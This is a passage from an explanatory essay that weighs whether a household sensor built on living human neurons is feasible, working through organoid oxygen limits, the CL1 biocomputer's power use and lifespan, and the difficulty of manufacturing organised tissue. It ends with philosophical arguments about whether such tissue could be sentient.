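4π*r*² × *D* × d*c*/d*r* = (4/3)π*r*³ × *M*.

The concentration *c* therefore rises outwards at a rate of *Mr*/3*D*. Adding up this rise from the centre to the surface, at radius *R*, gives a total difference of *MR*²/6*D*. When the difference equals *C*, the centre has no oxygen left, so the largest sphere that can stay alive throughout has the radius

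*R* = √(6*DC*/*M*).

Round textbook values are 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for *D* and 0.2 moles per cubic metre for *C*, the amount of oxygen in warm medium exposed to air. *M* can be estimated from the brain's power use, which *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) puts at roughly 20 watts. Burning glucose releases about 470 kilojoules per mole of oxygen, so an adult brain of 1.35 litres consumes about 0.032 moles per cubic metre per second. These values give an *R* of 0.27 millimetres. The limit for cortex would be slightly smaller, because grey matter uses more oxygen than the brain's average.

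Cells also die before the oxygen reaches zero. *Experimental and Computational Methods for the Study of Cerebral Organoids* gives an estimated critical concentration of 0.04 millimolar, a fifth of the surface value used here. Allowing for this lowers the limit to about 0.25 millimetres. A rough check is the observed limit of 0.216 millimetres that *On the shape of the radiation survival curve in tumor spheroids* uses for balls of tumour cells in well-aerated liquid.

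The organoids in the Braille experiment were about half a millimetre across, just small enough to avoid the problem. If the example device's 800,000 neurons formed a ball at the average density of an adult brain, it would be nearly 3 millimetres across, more than five times the limit.

Organoids do grow to that size, but much of the inside is in poor condition. *Air–liquid interface–centered oxygen engineering in human brain organoids* (Vijakumaran, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can reach 3 to 4 millimetres, but only cells within about 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres of the surface receive enough oxygen and nutrients. By day 60, more than half the cells between 0.15 and 0.6 millimetres below the surface are short of oxygen or dead.

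The same diffusion equation predicts such a living rim. In a sphere much larger than the limit, the rim's thickness approaches *R*/√3, or 0.16 millimetres at the adult rate of oxygen consumption. The observed rim is thicker, probably because immature tissue uses less oxygen. Vijakumaran and colleagues also cite a model in which a uniform ball of neurons stays alive up to a diameter of 1.4 millimetres. In the simple formula, that diameter corresponds to about a sixth of the adult consumption rate and a rim of 0.4 millimetres, at the upper end of what researchers observe. *Mathematical Models of Organoid Cultures* describes modelling by McMurtrey that also assumed low metabolic rates, and in which oxygen limited growth more than glucose did.

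A device maker who wants mature, active neurons has to use thinner tissue, because neurons use more oxygen the more they fire.

### Getting oxygen further in

The radius grows only with the square root of the oxygen concentration, so replacing air with pure oxygen would raise *C* about fivefold but only slightly more than double the radius. Too much oxygen can also damage cells.

Many laboratories keep organoids moving on shakers or in spinning bioreactors. This brings fresh medium to the surface, but oxygen still has to diffuse inwards from there. Reports differ on how much the movement helps. *In vitro human cell culture models in a bench‐to‐bedside approach to epilepsy* says that the core dies once an organoid grows beyond 3 to 4 millimetres, whereas *Cerebral Organoids* describes electrically active organoids of 5 to 6 millimetres with virtually no dead zones. This may be partly because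 the most active neurons tend to settle in the outer layers, while the centre contains less active cells or fluid-filled cavities. An organoid 5 millimetres wide may therefore contain only a thin shell of working neurons.

A more direct solution is to cut a mature organoid into live slices 0.2 to 0.5 millimetres thick and rest them on a porous membrane, with air above and medium below. A flat slice that takes up oxygen through both faces can be at most 2√(2*DC*/*M*) thick, or about 0.32 millimetres at adult rates of oxygen consumption, so the slices technicians use are close to this limit. Vijakumaran and colleagues report that Giandomenico's group found much better survival and maturation in such slices than in organoids under liquid. A slice would also fit well on a flat electrode array, though cutting it would sever some connections.

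Perfusion means pumping medium past or through the tissue. *Microfluidic device with brain extracellular matrix promotes structural and functional maturation* compared 30-day-old organoids in a device with flowing medium to others in an ordinary plate. Particles inside the tissue indicated oxygen levels by glowing more weakly where there was more oxygen. They glowed over twice as strongly in the plate, so the organoids in the device were getting more oxygen. This is evidence of a better oxygen supply at one age, but it doesn't establish a new maximum size for organoids.

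Blood vessels would get around the limit by bringing oxygen close to every cell, as they do in the body. Researchers have tried fusing organoids with balls of vessel-forming cells, or switching on ETV2, a gene that turns cells into vessel lining. But a vessel carries oxygen only if liquid flows through it, so a device would need a way to connect these tiny vessels to a pump. In their 2026 review, Vijakumaran and colleagues still list the lack of vessels as a major challenge and describe growth beyond 4 or 5 millimetres as difficult. For now, a flat culture is the practical choice for the example device.

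### The CL1 and its racks

Even a flat culture needs a lot of equipment. *CL1 Biocomputer* (2025), a page by D+I, which helped design the machine, describes a transparent case the size of a shoebox. The electrode dish sits in a heated holder, and tubes connect it to pumps, filters and gas-mixing chambers. Researchers can reach the dish through a single locking mechanism without contaminating it or interrupting life support. Cortical Labs says that all the life support is built in and keeps neurons alive for up to six months. Gizmodo's *This 35000 computer is powered by trapped human brain cells* puts the price at $35,000.

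Sources disagree about how many neurons a CL1 contains. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual figure of about 800,000, connected to an 8-square-millimetre array with 60 usable electrodes. Zhou and colleagues, many of whom work for Cortical Labs, placed only 200,000 on each chip. The difference matters little to the plumbing, but it makes any total for a whole rack uncertain.

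In 2026, Cortical Labs was running these machines at two sites. According to The Straits Times' *Forget silicon chip servers, Singapore's newest data centre needs to be fed*, the Melbourne site has 120 units and around 20 paying customers, including the research arms of companies and universities. Access to one CL1 costs them US$2,200 a month. The Singapore site, at the National University of Singapore, has 20 units and began operating on 16 July. The university's medical school runs it with Cortical Labs and the data-centre company DayOne. DayOne (2026) calls it a prototype and lists drug discovery and research on neurological disease among its uses. The partners hope to expand to as many as 1,000 units if regulators approve and the system passes energy and safety tests.

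Technicians in Singapore feed the cells every three days with sugar, micronutrients and substances that control acidity. A "self-contained" CL1 still needs regular care from a trained person, and a household would not have one.

### The energy budget

The usual argument for saving energy starts with the brain, which uses 20 watts for 86 billion neurons. That is about 0.23 billionths of a watt per neuron, or 0.19 milliwatts for 800,000 neurons. This estimate is generous because it includes the energy used by the rest of the brain, including the support cells.

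At that rate the cells would also burn only about a milligram of glucose a day, or less than half a gram a year, which a device could easily carry. It would still need fresh medium, because waste builds up and some of the other ingredients break down.

The machinery around the cells uses far more energy than they do. Zhou and colleagues took 96,186 power readings from 67 CL1 units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts, with 98 per cent of readings between 10.6 and 25.5 watts. The median is about 120,000 times the power the neurons are estimated to need, and slightly more than a whole human brain uses. At that rate, one unit would consume about 200 kilowatt-hours a year.

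Some descriptions understate the system's power use. Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available* says it uses "just a few watts". The Straits Times gives a more realistic 30 watts but says this is less than a handheld calculator uses, when it is thousands of times more. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, reports the company's own recent figure of about 25 watts, which agrees with the measurements.

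Supporters often compare these figures with those of computers that use much more power. Zhou and colleagues mention workstations with graphics processors that use around 600 watts, and IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) compares a CL1 rack at 800 to 1,000 watts with specialised AI racks at more than 100 kilowatts. A lower power draw saves energy only if the machine does comparable work, and IO+ points out that nobody has published a benchmark to test this.

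Talavera and Ulmann cite estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would make it a thousand to a million times as efficient as the Frontier supercomputer. If neurons on a chip computed as much as neurons in a brain, which is a generous assumption, a culture of 800,000 would perform roughly 9 billion to 9 trillion operations a second. At the CL1's 22.7 watts, the culture would be somewhere between about 130 times less efficient than Frontier and seven or eight times more efficient. The pumps, heater and electronics use enough power to cancel nearly all of the brain's advantage. Even this comparison may overstate the culture's efficiency, and Zhou and colleagues warn that neurons don't perform arithmetic in a way that such figures can measure.

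Comparing neuron cultures with artificial networks on a single task avoids that difficulty. Zhou and colleagues had cultures steer a simulated agent around a six-by-six grid towards food, using a signal that indicated the direction of the food's smell. They tried about 1,300 ways of encoding the signal and found 12 that consistently led to learning. With those 12 encodings, the cultures did better than a small artificial neural network that had made the same number of moves. The network needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up.

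Learning from fewer examples is an advantage, but here it didn't save energy. A run had five episodes with two-minute rests between them, and a CL1 would use about 11 kilojoules during the rests alone. The artificial network had a single hidden layer of eight units, so an ordinary processor would use far less than a joule on the arithmetic for a few hundred extra moves.

The balance might improve if one pump and heater could support many more neurons, because the power for life support would not have to grow in proportion. A door sensor offers little scope for that because its job is small, and it would have to keep its cells warm all day, even when nobody comes to the door. Hon Weng Chong, the chief executive of Cortical Labs, conceded to The Straits Times that silicon is far better for fast and precise calculation, but recommended neurons for unpredictable settings where data are scarce.

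### How long the cells last

Six months is short for a household appliance but respectable for a neural culture. Talavera and Ulmann say organoids last from about 100 days to 15 months or more, depending on their care and use. In August 2026, Paola Arlotta's group at Harvard reported organoids that had lived for over five years, compared with a previous record of 694 days, according to Harvard FAS's *Lab-grown brain ‘organoids’ set longevity record*. Each is the size of a peppercorn and has more than a million cells. Some have since reached seven years.

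The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that the long-lived organoids began losing neuronal signals after about a year. Neurons are more fragile than astrocytes, so an old organoid can be alive but contain fewer of the neurons a sensor would depend on.

The group had more success with a medium that encourages neurons to fire. It contained less glucose than usual, salt concentrations closer to those in the body, and an added nutrient to supply energy. After a year, every organoid in this medium produced vigorous bursts of activity, while none in the ordinary medium did. NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026) says the activity lasted at least two years. That figure is more useful to a device maker than the five-year record, and it is four times the CL1's stated maximum.

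This result alone is not enough reason to expect a cartridge to last two years. The organoids grew in an isolated incubator under expert care, which Harvard FAS describes as difficult and expensive to sustain for years, and they did not have to recognise anyone. Earlier research suggests that spontaneous firing helps neurons survive, so regular use might be good for a culture. But responses faded in the organoids that Nadimi and colleagues stimulated repeatedly, which suggests that regular use could also make a culture less useful.

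Cells may deteriorate long before they die. *Klotho inhibits neuronal senescence in human brain organoids* found a marked increase at 10 and 13 weeks in cellular senescence, a lasting decline in which cells can no longer divide. Those organoids were under the stresses of thick tissue, so a flat culture might fare better. Arlotta also doubts that time alone will produce a fully mature brain in a dish. In *‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains*, she told Scientific American that organoids lack blood vessels, large-scale brain structure and sensory input from a body, and that "at some point, you need much more".

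### What the example device would need

The most practical design would put the culture and everything that touches it into a sealed, replaceable cartridge: the chip, tubing, filter and a pouch of medium. The pump and heater could stay in the base and work through the cartridge wall, so the owner would never open the sterile part. The base would also need a small supply of carbon dioxide, unless the makers found a medium that kept neurons healthy without it.

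If the device needed as much medium as the poster's prototype, the owner would have to supply 40 millilitres, a little under three tablespoons, every two weeks. A six-month supply would be about half a litre, which is too much to fit in something the size of a smoke alarm and would go stale in a warm case. Keeping a box of small pouches in the kitchen fridge would be simpler, and the device could send an alert to the owner's phone when it needed a new one. With present technology, the whole device would probably be closer in size to the CL1 than to a palm.

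Making each cartridge would take about three months. Zhou and colleagues grew cortical neurons for 30 days before freezing them in liquid nitrogen, then thawed them, placed them on chips and let them mature for another 60 days. A factory could stock frozen cells, but it could not post them to customers, who would have no way to place them on the chip and, even if they could, would have to wait two months for them to mature.

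The company would therefore have to ship living cultures. They would need warmth, oxygen and a steady level of carbon dioxide throughout the journey, because a parcel can easily spend longer than three or four hours in a van. Running a CL1 from a battery for two days would take about 1.1 kilowatt-hours, the capacity of some 20 laptop batteries. A courier box that only kept the cells alive should need much less, especially with good insulation. The box would also have to protect the cells from jolts and from any air bubble that came loose on the way.

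Once installed, the device would be vulnerable to ordinary accidents. A power cut lasting an evening could kill the culture unless the base had a backup battery. Afternoon sun on the shelf could overheat the cells, since the heater couldn't cool them. A leaking seal could let in bacteria, and antibiotics in the medium would not stop every infection. If the pump stopped, the cells would run short of oxygen, and restoring the flow might not undo the damage. Vijakumaran and colleagues describe organoid experiments in which cells began dividing again after a period of low oxygen, but one group of mature neurons remained badly depleted.

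Slow decline would be harder to detect than sudden death. Dead neurons produce no spikes, so simple software could detect them. An ageing culture might keep firing while its responses drifted away from those the decoder was trained on, and the sensor would gradually misidentify the lodger as a stranger. The base could check for this each night by replaying a stored set of camera readings and comparing the culture's responses with earlier ones. It could also use these readings to train the new decoder that each replacement cartridge would need. The owner would change cartridges at least twice a year and have to dispose of a chamber of human neurons each time, which raises moral and practical questions.

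## Why organised neural tissue is hard to manufacture

A company that had solved feeding and delivery would still need every cartridge to do the same job. It could count the neurons it placed on each chip but would have little control over how they connected, and a nervous system's abilities depend heavily on its connections.

### More neurons than a fly

The example device has almost five times as many neurons as a fruit fly. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* gives 166,700 for a male, including the nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. Flies see, smell, hear, walk and fly with roughly this many neurons. They also navigate over distances, interact with other flies and form long-term memories, according to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The Pong cultures had several times as many cells as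 a fly has neurons, but a rally of four hits was classed as long.

The fly figures come from a connectome, a map of neurons and the synapses between them. According to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), seven electron microscopes took 13 months to image the nervous system in thin layers, software traced the neurons, and people spent about 44 working years correcting the result. The published version sorts the neurons into 11,710 types, with an average of about 14 neurons per type.

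A "type" here is a group of cells that are each more similar to cells in a different brain than to any other cell in their own, the definition used in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024). Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 per cent of the neurons in their map to types in earlier maps, which came from other flies. No two flies have the same experiences, so most of this shared arrangement must come from genes and development. In a flat culture, by contrast, the cells settle wherever they land, and a neuron in one dish has no particular counterpart in the next.

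Small differences in wiring can have large effects, and counting neurons would reveal almost none of these differences. Just under 5 per cent of the neurons in a male fly's brain are either unique to males or differ in form from the female version, and about 12 per cent show some difference in their connections. Most of the sensory and motor neurons are the same in both sexes. The differences cluster in higher brain centres, where the same sensory information goes into different circuits, so males and females can respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways.

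The genome does not fix every detail, though. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, a 2023 preprint by Schlegel and colleagues, reports that strong connections are highly conserved but that the number of synapses in a connection varies surprisingly, even within one animal. The most common cell type in the mushroom body, a region that flies need for learning and memory, was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in another. Schlegel and colleagues found signs that flies compensate by adjusting excitation while keeping its ratio to inhibition steady. A working nervous system can evidently tolerate much variation, provided its overall plan is intact.

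A fly's neurons also control a body. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) maps a female fly with about 15,600 sensory neurons, not counting most of the light-sensitive cells in its eyes. Some of these sensory neurons detect harmful stimuli to the abdomen, and others monitor oxygen. About 800 motor neurons drive the muscles. By contrast, the neurons in the Pong and Braille experiments received all their input through eight electrodes.

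A fly's wiring suggests that the strongest influences on its muscles and glands usually come from sensors in the same part of the body. Brain regions involved in learning and navigation regulate these local loops but are not essential for action. The wiring shows only which neurons could affect which others, and experiments are needed to confirm that they do. If these estimates are right, much of what a fly does comes from loops through its legs, gut and wings, and a culture of neurons has no equivalent of these however many cells it contains.

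Flies also have neurons that release neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole circuits respond. A culture of cortical neurons has few or no such cells, because in a mammal's brain they sit mainly in deeper regions. The culture also lacks any built-in link between a smell and an action. Berg and colleagues traced a pathway from a fly's smell and humidity receptors to the neurons that move its front legs, and some of the inputs respond to odours that repel flies. The neurons in the door sensor would receive sour milk as a pattern of pulses, with no more connection to avoidance than the pattern for fresh milk.

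### How far growth can be steered

In an embryo, signalling molecules spread from particular places, and cells develop into different parts of the brain depending partly on how much of each signal reaches them. Technicians can add similar molecules to the medium to grow an organoid that resembles a chosen region, such as the cortex or spinal cord, but *Advancing the Translational Pipeline* explains that such an organoid tends not to develop several regions by itself. Conventional organoids can reproduce more of the brain's regional variety, but *Brain organoids as models of extracellular vesicle–mediated human neural communication* notes that chance plays a large part in the resulting pattern.

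To combine regions more predictably, researchers grow them separately and fuse them into an assembloid. Neurons then migrate or send fibres across the join. The table gives examples from the reviews *Novel advanced patient-derived in vitro models of pediatric movement disorders*, *Recreating the human brain* and *Organoids*.

| Tissues joined | What happens between them | What the circuit does in a brain |
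|---|---|---|
| Two parts of the forebrain | Inhibitory neurons migrate into the cortical tissue and join its circuits | Balances excitation in the cortex |
| Thalamus and cortex | Each sends excitatory fibres to the other | Processes sensory information |
| Cortex and striatum | Cortical fibres grow into the striatal tissue | Contributes to motivation, movement and decisions |
| Striatum and midbrain | Loops form in which dopamine can alter activity | Contributes to motivated behaviour and motor learning |
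| Cortex, spinal cord and muscle | Activity in the cortical tissue makes the muscle contract | Produces voluntary movement |

In the muscle experiment, Andersen and colleagues (2020) used a virus to give the cortical neurons a protein that made them fire in response to light. When the researchers shone light on the tissue, signals travelled through connections the cells had formed on their own, from the cortical neurons to motor neurons in the spinal part and then to the muscle, which twitched.

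However, a fibre may reach the right region but not the right cell. Fusion also loses some of the gradients, boundaries and in-between areas that form in a developing brain, according to *Organizers in a dish*. For a door sensor, the combination of thalamus and cortex looks the most useful, but an encoder would still have to deliver the camera's signal to the thalamic tissue in a form it could use.

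The cells themselves are less of a problem than their arrangement. *Lessons about physiological relevance learned from large-scale meta-analysis of co-expression networks* discusses an atlas of about 1.7 million organoid cells grown with many methods. The cells were under more stress than those in a developing brain, but the stress had little effect on their identity.

Brain organoids often lack some cell types entirely. Microglia, the brain's immune cells, come from a different part of the embryo than neurons, and *Cerebral Organoids and Antisense Oligonucleotide Therapeutics* reported in 2022 that forebrain organoids typically lacked them unless researchers used special methods. Oligodendrocytes, which insulate nerve fibres, appeared only after three months. *The RNA and protein landscapes of mouse brain organoids* compared 21-day mouse organoids with newborn mouse brains and found 1,357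 genes that differed in activity. Many of the genes that were more active in the real brain were related to blood vessels or inflammation. A sensor might work without microglia or insulation, but tissue that lacks them is a poor guide to what a mature brain could do.

Even with every cell type present, the tissue would be immature. Talavera and Ulmann compare today's organoids to early stages of an embryo's brain at best. Growing organoids for longer helps only up to a point, and Arlotta named sensory input as one of the things her long-lived organoids lacked. Sensory experience strongly affects how a brain develops. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that when one of a kitten's eyes was kept shut early in life, few neurons in its visual cortex later responded to that eye.

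A manufacturer could give the neurons some experience by connecting the camera during the 60 days they spend maturing on the chip, and this might well improve their responses. But eight electrodes provide far less input than an eye, and the kitten's visual cortex already had an inherited arrangement for experience to refine.

### Why each unit would need its own training

Finished tissue can vary in how well it performs. In the Braille experiment, the classifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between the best and worst of the three organoids. Three are too few to estimate how many in a factory batch would pass a test, but a gap that large would matter in a product. Talavera and Ulmann attribute such variation partly to spontaneous changes during growth and partly to sensitivity to the medium and the method. Flat cultures vary too. Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026), in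 *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, note that living networks differ between cultures and within one culture over time, and that their behaviour is only partly predictable.

Better methods can reduce some of these differences. *Neural Organoid Models as a Platform for Studying Disease Mechanisms* describes "chimeroids", which researchers make by growing stem cells partway towards cortex, separating the cells and letting them form new organoids. These organoids are more uniform in cortical identity, and a factory might use similar mixing to even out its batches. But two organoids with the same proportions of cell types can still have different connections, which determine how the tissue responds to a pulse.

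Training would not carry over from one unit to the next either. When an ordinary neural network learns to recognise faces, the result is a list of numbers that a factory can copy onto a million chips. In living tissue, the synapses and cells that process a signal also hold whatever the tissue has learned, so that learning is lost when the tissue dies. Talavera and Ulmann call systems whose hardware and software are inseparable in this way "mortal computers".

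To copy a trained culture, someone would have to read the state of its synapses and reproduce it in other cells. The fly connectome gives some idea of how hard the reading would be. The nervous system occupied only 0.082 cubic millimetres, but mapping it required dead tissue and 44 years of labour. Even so, Berg and colleagues could assign both ends of a synaptic connection to neurons with corrected reconstructions in only about 40 per cent of cases. Such a map shows where synapses are but gives only a rough idea of their strength. Reproducing the synapses would be harder still, because nobody can build millions of them between chosen neurons.

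Each fly has to learn for itself which smells lead to food, but it starts with a large advantage because its inherited wiring gives it useful responses before it has learned anything. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) calls this evolutionary "pre-training". The neurons in the example device have a complete human genome, but they grew outside the embryo, where that genome would normally help to organise a brain.

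A company could copy the training procedure, including the encoder settings and the feedback rule, and apply it to each unit. Quality control would mean training every cartridge, or at least fitting a decoder to it. This may be practical. Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 samples, which takes about 22 minutes at one letter a second. A hundred test stations working day and night could do the same for a million cartridges in about five months. Makers of other precise sensors also calibrate them one at a time. The tissue itself might cost little, since Talavera and Ulmann cite less than a dollar for growing an organoid of about 100,000 cells.

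The factory's calibration might not last, because the neurons would continue to mature in the box and their responses could fade with use. The factory also couldn't train them to recognise the owner's family, so the owner would have to repeat part of the process at home, and again whenever the culture drifted. If the learning were in the tissue rather than the decoder, and faded as quickly as it did in the cart-pole organoids, which lost their improvement in 45 minutes, the factory training would be lost before the device was delivered.

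### Does complexity rule the device out?

Talavera and Ulmann conclude that brain organoids are both too complex and not complex enough for advanced computing. Organoids lack the variety of cells and structures in a brain, yet engineers still cannot fully understand or control them. A sceptic could go further and argue that the living-neuron device is impossible, because recognising faces or smells takes an organised brain and nobody can manufacture one.

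Manufacturing organised neural tissue is possible in principle, because no law of nature prevents it. A fertilised fly egg produces an entire nervous system in about ten days, and that nervous system would fit inside a cube less than half a millimetre on each side.

The complexity of individual neurons does not by itself make neural tissue hard to manufacture. Patel and colleagues cite research in which an artificial network needed five to eight hidden layers to imitate a detailed model of a single rat cortical neuron. Someone simulating the device would have to reproduce that kind of complexity, but someone building it would use cells that already have it. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years without understanding how a yeast cell works, but they needed yeast that behaved much the same from one batch to the next, and neural tissue is not yet that consistent.

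The argument is stronger as a claim about present methods. Nobody can yet grow tissue with wiring chosen in advance, make its learning last for months on demand, or transfer that learning to another unit, so a device that depends on any of these cannot be built for now. But researchers fused forebrain organoids in 2017 and had used an assembloid to move muscle by 2020, so it would be rash to assume that these limits are permanent.

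A simple task may not need an organised brain. A sensor that only has to tell fresh milk from sour could use the neurons as a reservoir, in which case it would hardly matter which neuron connected to which. Talavera and Ulmann list experiments in which neuronal cultures did basic image processing and learned to separate mixed signals, which is similar to following one voice among several. They also report that after four rounds of training, Brainoware predicted a chaotic equation about as well as a standard artificial network, which needed 50 rounds to overtake it. The variation in the mushroom body also supports this, since both flies presumably learned smells despite the large difference in cell numbers.

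This answer defeats the argument from complexity for simple devices, but a cheap chip could also do such a simple task. Patel and colleagues, who include Kagan and another Cortical Labs researcher, acknowledge that neuromorphic hardware, silicon designed to imitate spiking neurons, is currently more scalable and robust than living tissue. Any advantage for neurons would also be hard to demonstrate. Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, say the field still lacks well-defined interfaces, coding schemes and ways to benchmark its systems.

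A fly's neurons have the organisation that the culture lacks, so what a fly can do with a small number of neurons doesn't show that a culture could do the same. Carlos Ribeiro, whose team contributed to the map of the male fly, suggested in Live Science's *new map of a male fly central nervous system* that the fly's neural architecture could inspire more efficient artificial systems. Engineers could apply that architecture in silicon, which doesn't need the nutrients that living neurons do. People might still buy a living sensor as a curiosity.

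### Why better tissue is less reassuring

A flat culture with a trained decoder is the easiest device for a company to build and probably the least likely to be sentient. It has no distinct brain regions, no reward system and no body to protect. These absences make sentience less likely on any view that ties feeling to how a nervous system is organised.

The small number of neurons is a much weaker reason for confidence. A culture of 800,000 neurons has far fewer than the 86 billion in a human brain, but more than a fly, which has about 200,000 by the philosopher Godfrey-Smith's rough estimate. His *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023) takes seriously the possibility that flies have experiences. He argues, partly from electrical rhythms in fly brains, that very different architectures can support features relevant to experience, such as attention and sleep, so lacking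 a cortex would not rule experience out. But he also thinks that having a point of view plays a role, and that animals acquire one through sensing, acting and processing that links the two. A culture that receives eight channels of pulses and only triggers a light does very little of this.

Improvements to the tissue would weaken these reasons. Haussler thought that lasting learning would probably require several brain regions. An engineer might add thalamic tissue to handle sensory signals, then midbrain tissue so that dopamine could reinforce correct answers, then a closed loop that let the neurons aim the camera. Each step has a technical justification, such as higher accuracy or less frequent recalibration, but also makes the device more like the animals that people already suspect of having feelings. Godfrey-Smith doubts that any sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest. If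 he is right, no single upgrade would be an obvious place to stop. He expects that organoids may pose practical problems "quite soon", and that hybrids may too once they have enough neural tissue.

Commercial pressure would also push companies towards more organised tissue. A flat culture competes with a chip that costs very little and needs no feeding, so a company would have to find a task that chips do badly. It might promise a sensor that could learn a new lodger's face after seeing it two or three times and remember it for months. On present evidence, that would take tissue with more organisation than a flat culture, perhaps including a working reward system. The company could then no longer cite the crudeness of the tissue as a reason not to worry about sentience.

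## Whether living material makes the difference

Anyone who worries about the example device but not about a phone that recognises faces must think some difference between them matters. The obvious difference is the living tissue, but neurons also grow, adapt and fire in bursts, which a processor does not. So the worry could be about the material itself or about the activity it makes possible.

### Four cases

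Comparing the device with three other systems helps to separate what a system is made of from what it does. The device contains living neurons, but they have very little of a brain's organisation. An ordinary chip running face-recognition software does the same job without any living cells. A silicon duplicate of a human brain, which nobody can build, would be organised like a brain but contain no living neurons. A fly has living neurons organised into a nervous system that controls a body.

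If sentience depends on living material, the device should be grouped with the fly, and the silicon duplicate of a person with the chip. If it depends on organisation instead, the duplicate should be grouped with the person, and the device may be closer to the chip than to the fly. Opinions about chips and flies are less useful for telling which view someone holds, because a chip has neither living neurons nor a brain's organisation, and a fly has both.

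### Functionalism and the replacement argument

Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised, whatever its material. Pain, for example, would be the state that injury normally causes and that makes a creature distressed and eager to escape. The organisation includes causes and effects inside the system as well as its inputs and outputs, so a functionalist can treat the device and the chip differently if their internal organisation differs, even though both recognise the lodger.

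Computational functionalism is the more specific view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. In the sense that applies to digital computers, a computation is a series of steps that turns one string of symbols into another. Only the order of the steps matters, so a machine that took a century over each step would perform the same computation. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, says in 80,000 Hours' *Anil Seth on the predictive brain and how to study consciousness* that people often confuse this view with functionalism in general, although it is a much stronger claim. A mind could depend on its organisation without being a computation, for instance if the exact timing of its activity or the way a chemical spread through its tissue mattered.

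The best-known argument that silicon could be conscious is a thought experiment. Zenon Pylyshyn may have been the first to propose it, in 1980, and the philosopher David Chalmers later developed it in detail. In the thought experiment, a surgeon replaces one neuron in a human brain with an electronic part that produces the same output for every input. The neighbouring cells receive the signals they would have received anyway, so the person behaves as before. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until the whole brain is electronic.

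If experience needed living cells, it would have to disappear during the operation, either suddenly or gradually. Sudden loss is hard to believe, because replacing a single cell would have to cause it. Gradual fading is also strange, because the person would go on talking happily about her coffee while tasting less and less of it. The argument's conclusion is that her experience survives and that consciousness does not need living material. In another version by Chalmers, a switch passes control back and forth between the living brain and an electronic copy, and the person's behaviour stays the same.

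The philosopher Ned Block objects that this assumes its own conclusion. If consciousness does depend on living cells, the person's experience will change during the operation, whatever she says about it. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, adds that she might not notice, because a change in experience is not always experienced as a change. Her behaviour could therefore stay the same while her experience changed. But Block's side must then accept that a person could be wrong about whether she tasted anything at all, which is a much bigger mistake than overlooking a gradual change.

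### Whether an electronic part could do the same thing as a neuron

Godfrey-Smith, influenced by the philosopher Rosa Cao, thinks the argument goes wrong earlier, when it supposes that an electronic part could do "the same thing" as a neuron. He argues that functional similarity is a matter of degree. A part might respond a millisecond late, or two parts might be slightly less synchronised than the cells they replaced. People can describe what a neuron does in coarse or fine detail, so it makes no sense to ask how exact a "perfect" duplicate would have to be. As the surgeon replaced more cells, small differences would accumulate in the brain and in the person's behaviour, so the argument gives no reason to think that her experience would stay the same.

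Some of what neurons do would be especially hard to copy. Seth takes one example from Cao: nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes freely through cell membranes, so an electronic part would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. He takes another from Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, whose work suggests that some spikes protect a neuron from harmful by-products of its own metabolism. A silicon part has no such metabolism, so it would not need to fire at those moments. Seth concludes in a later essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, that the replacement argument fails "at its first hurdle".

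Chalmers replies that because neurons are noisy, an electronic part only has to stay within a neuron's normal range, not match the neuron on every occasion. Suppose that a certain pulse makes a neuron fire after three to five milliseconds, and that the exact delay varies at random. An electronic part that fires after four milliseconds does what the neuron might have done. Godfrey-Smith discusses this reply in a note to his talk.

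Godfrey-Smith answers that the noise is part of how living systems work. Neurons also change through their own activity, so they don't respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice. In an extreme example, responses faded in the organoids that Nadimi and colleagues stimulated day after day. A part that stayed within the normal range for one pulse could gradually diverge from the neuron over thousands of pulses, as each response altered the next.

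An engineer could add random variation to the part and let its responses change with use. Each improvement would make it more like a neuron, and the two sides would then disagree only about how much detail matters. In 80,000 Hours, Seth says that functionalism becomes the view that the material matters if it is fine-grained enough to count the roles of fields and atoms. Small differences in timing can't be decisive by themselves, since a mild fever changes how fast neurons work without making anyone unconscious. The critic needs to identify a difference that matters to experience. Godfrey-Smith accepts this, and says his objection removes a reason for thinking the material is irrelevant but does not show that it is relevant.

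Measurements could settle part of this dispute. Seth describes mathematical tests of whether a coarse description of a system leaves out anything that would help predict its behaviour. Properly working computers pass these tests by design, because a programmer can predict what software will do without knowing the voltages in the chip, but brains might not pass them. A flat culture would be convenient to test because its cells sit directly on the electrodes. If detailed information about the cells' chemistry did not improve predictions of their firing, copying the firing pattern might be enough to copy what the culture does. The result would show how detailed a functional copy has to be, though it would not directly show whether the culture has experiences.

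### Electrical rhythms and attention in flies

Godfrey-Smith proposes that nervous systems combine two kinds of activity that matter to experience. Neurons affect particular other neurons through synapses, as in any network. Electrical rhythms also extend across large parts of the brain, and doctors record them from the scalp as brain waves. These rhythms depend more on movements of charged particles that are too weak to make a neuron fire. In people, they appear to have a role in attention, sleep, anaesthesia and combining information from the senses.

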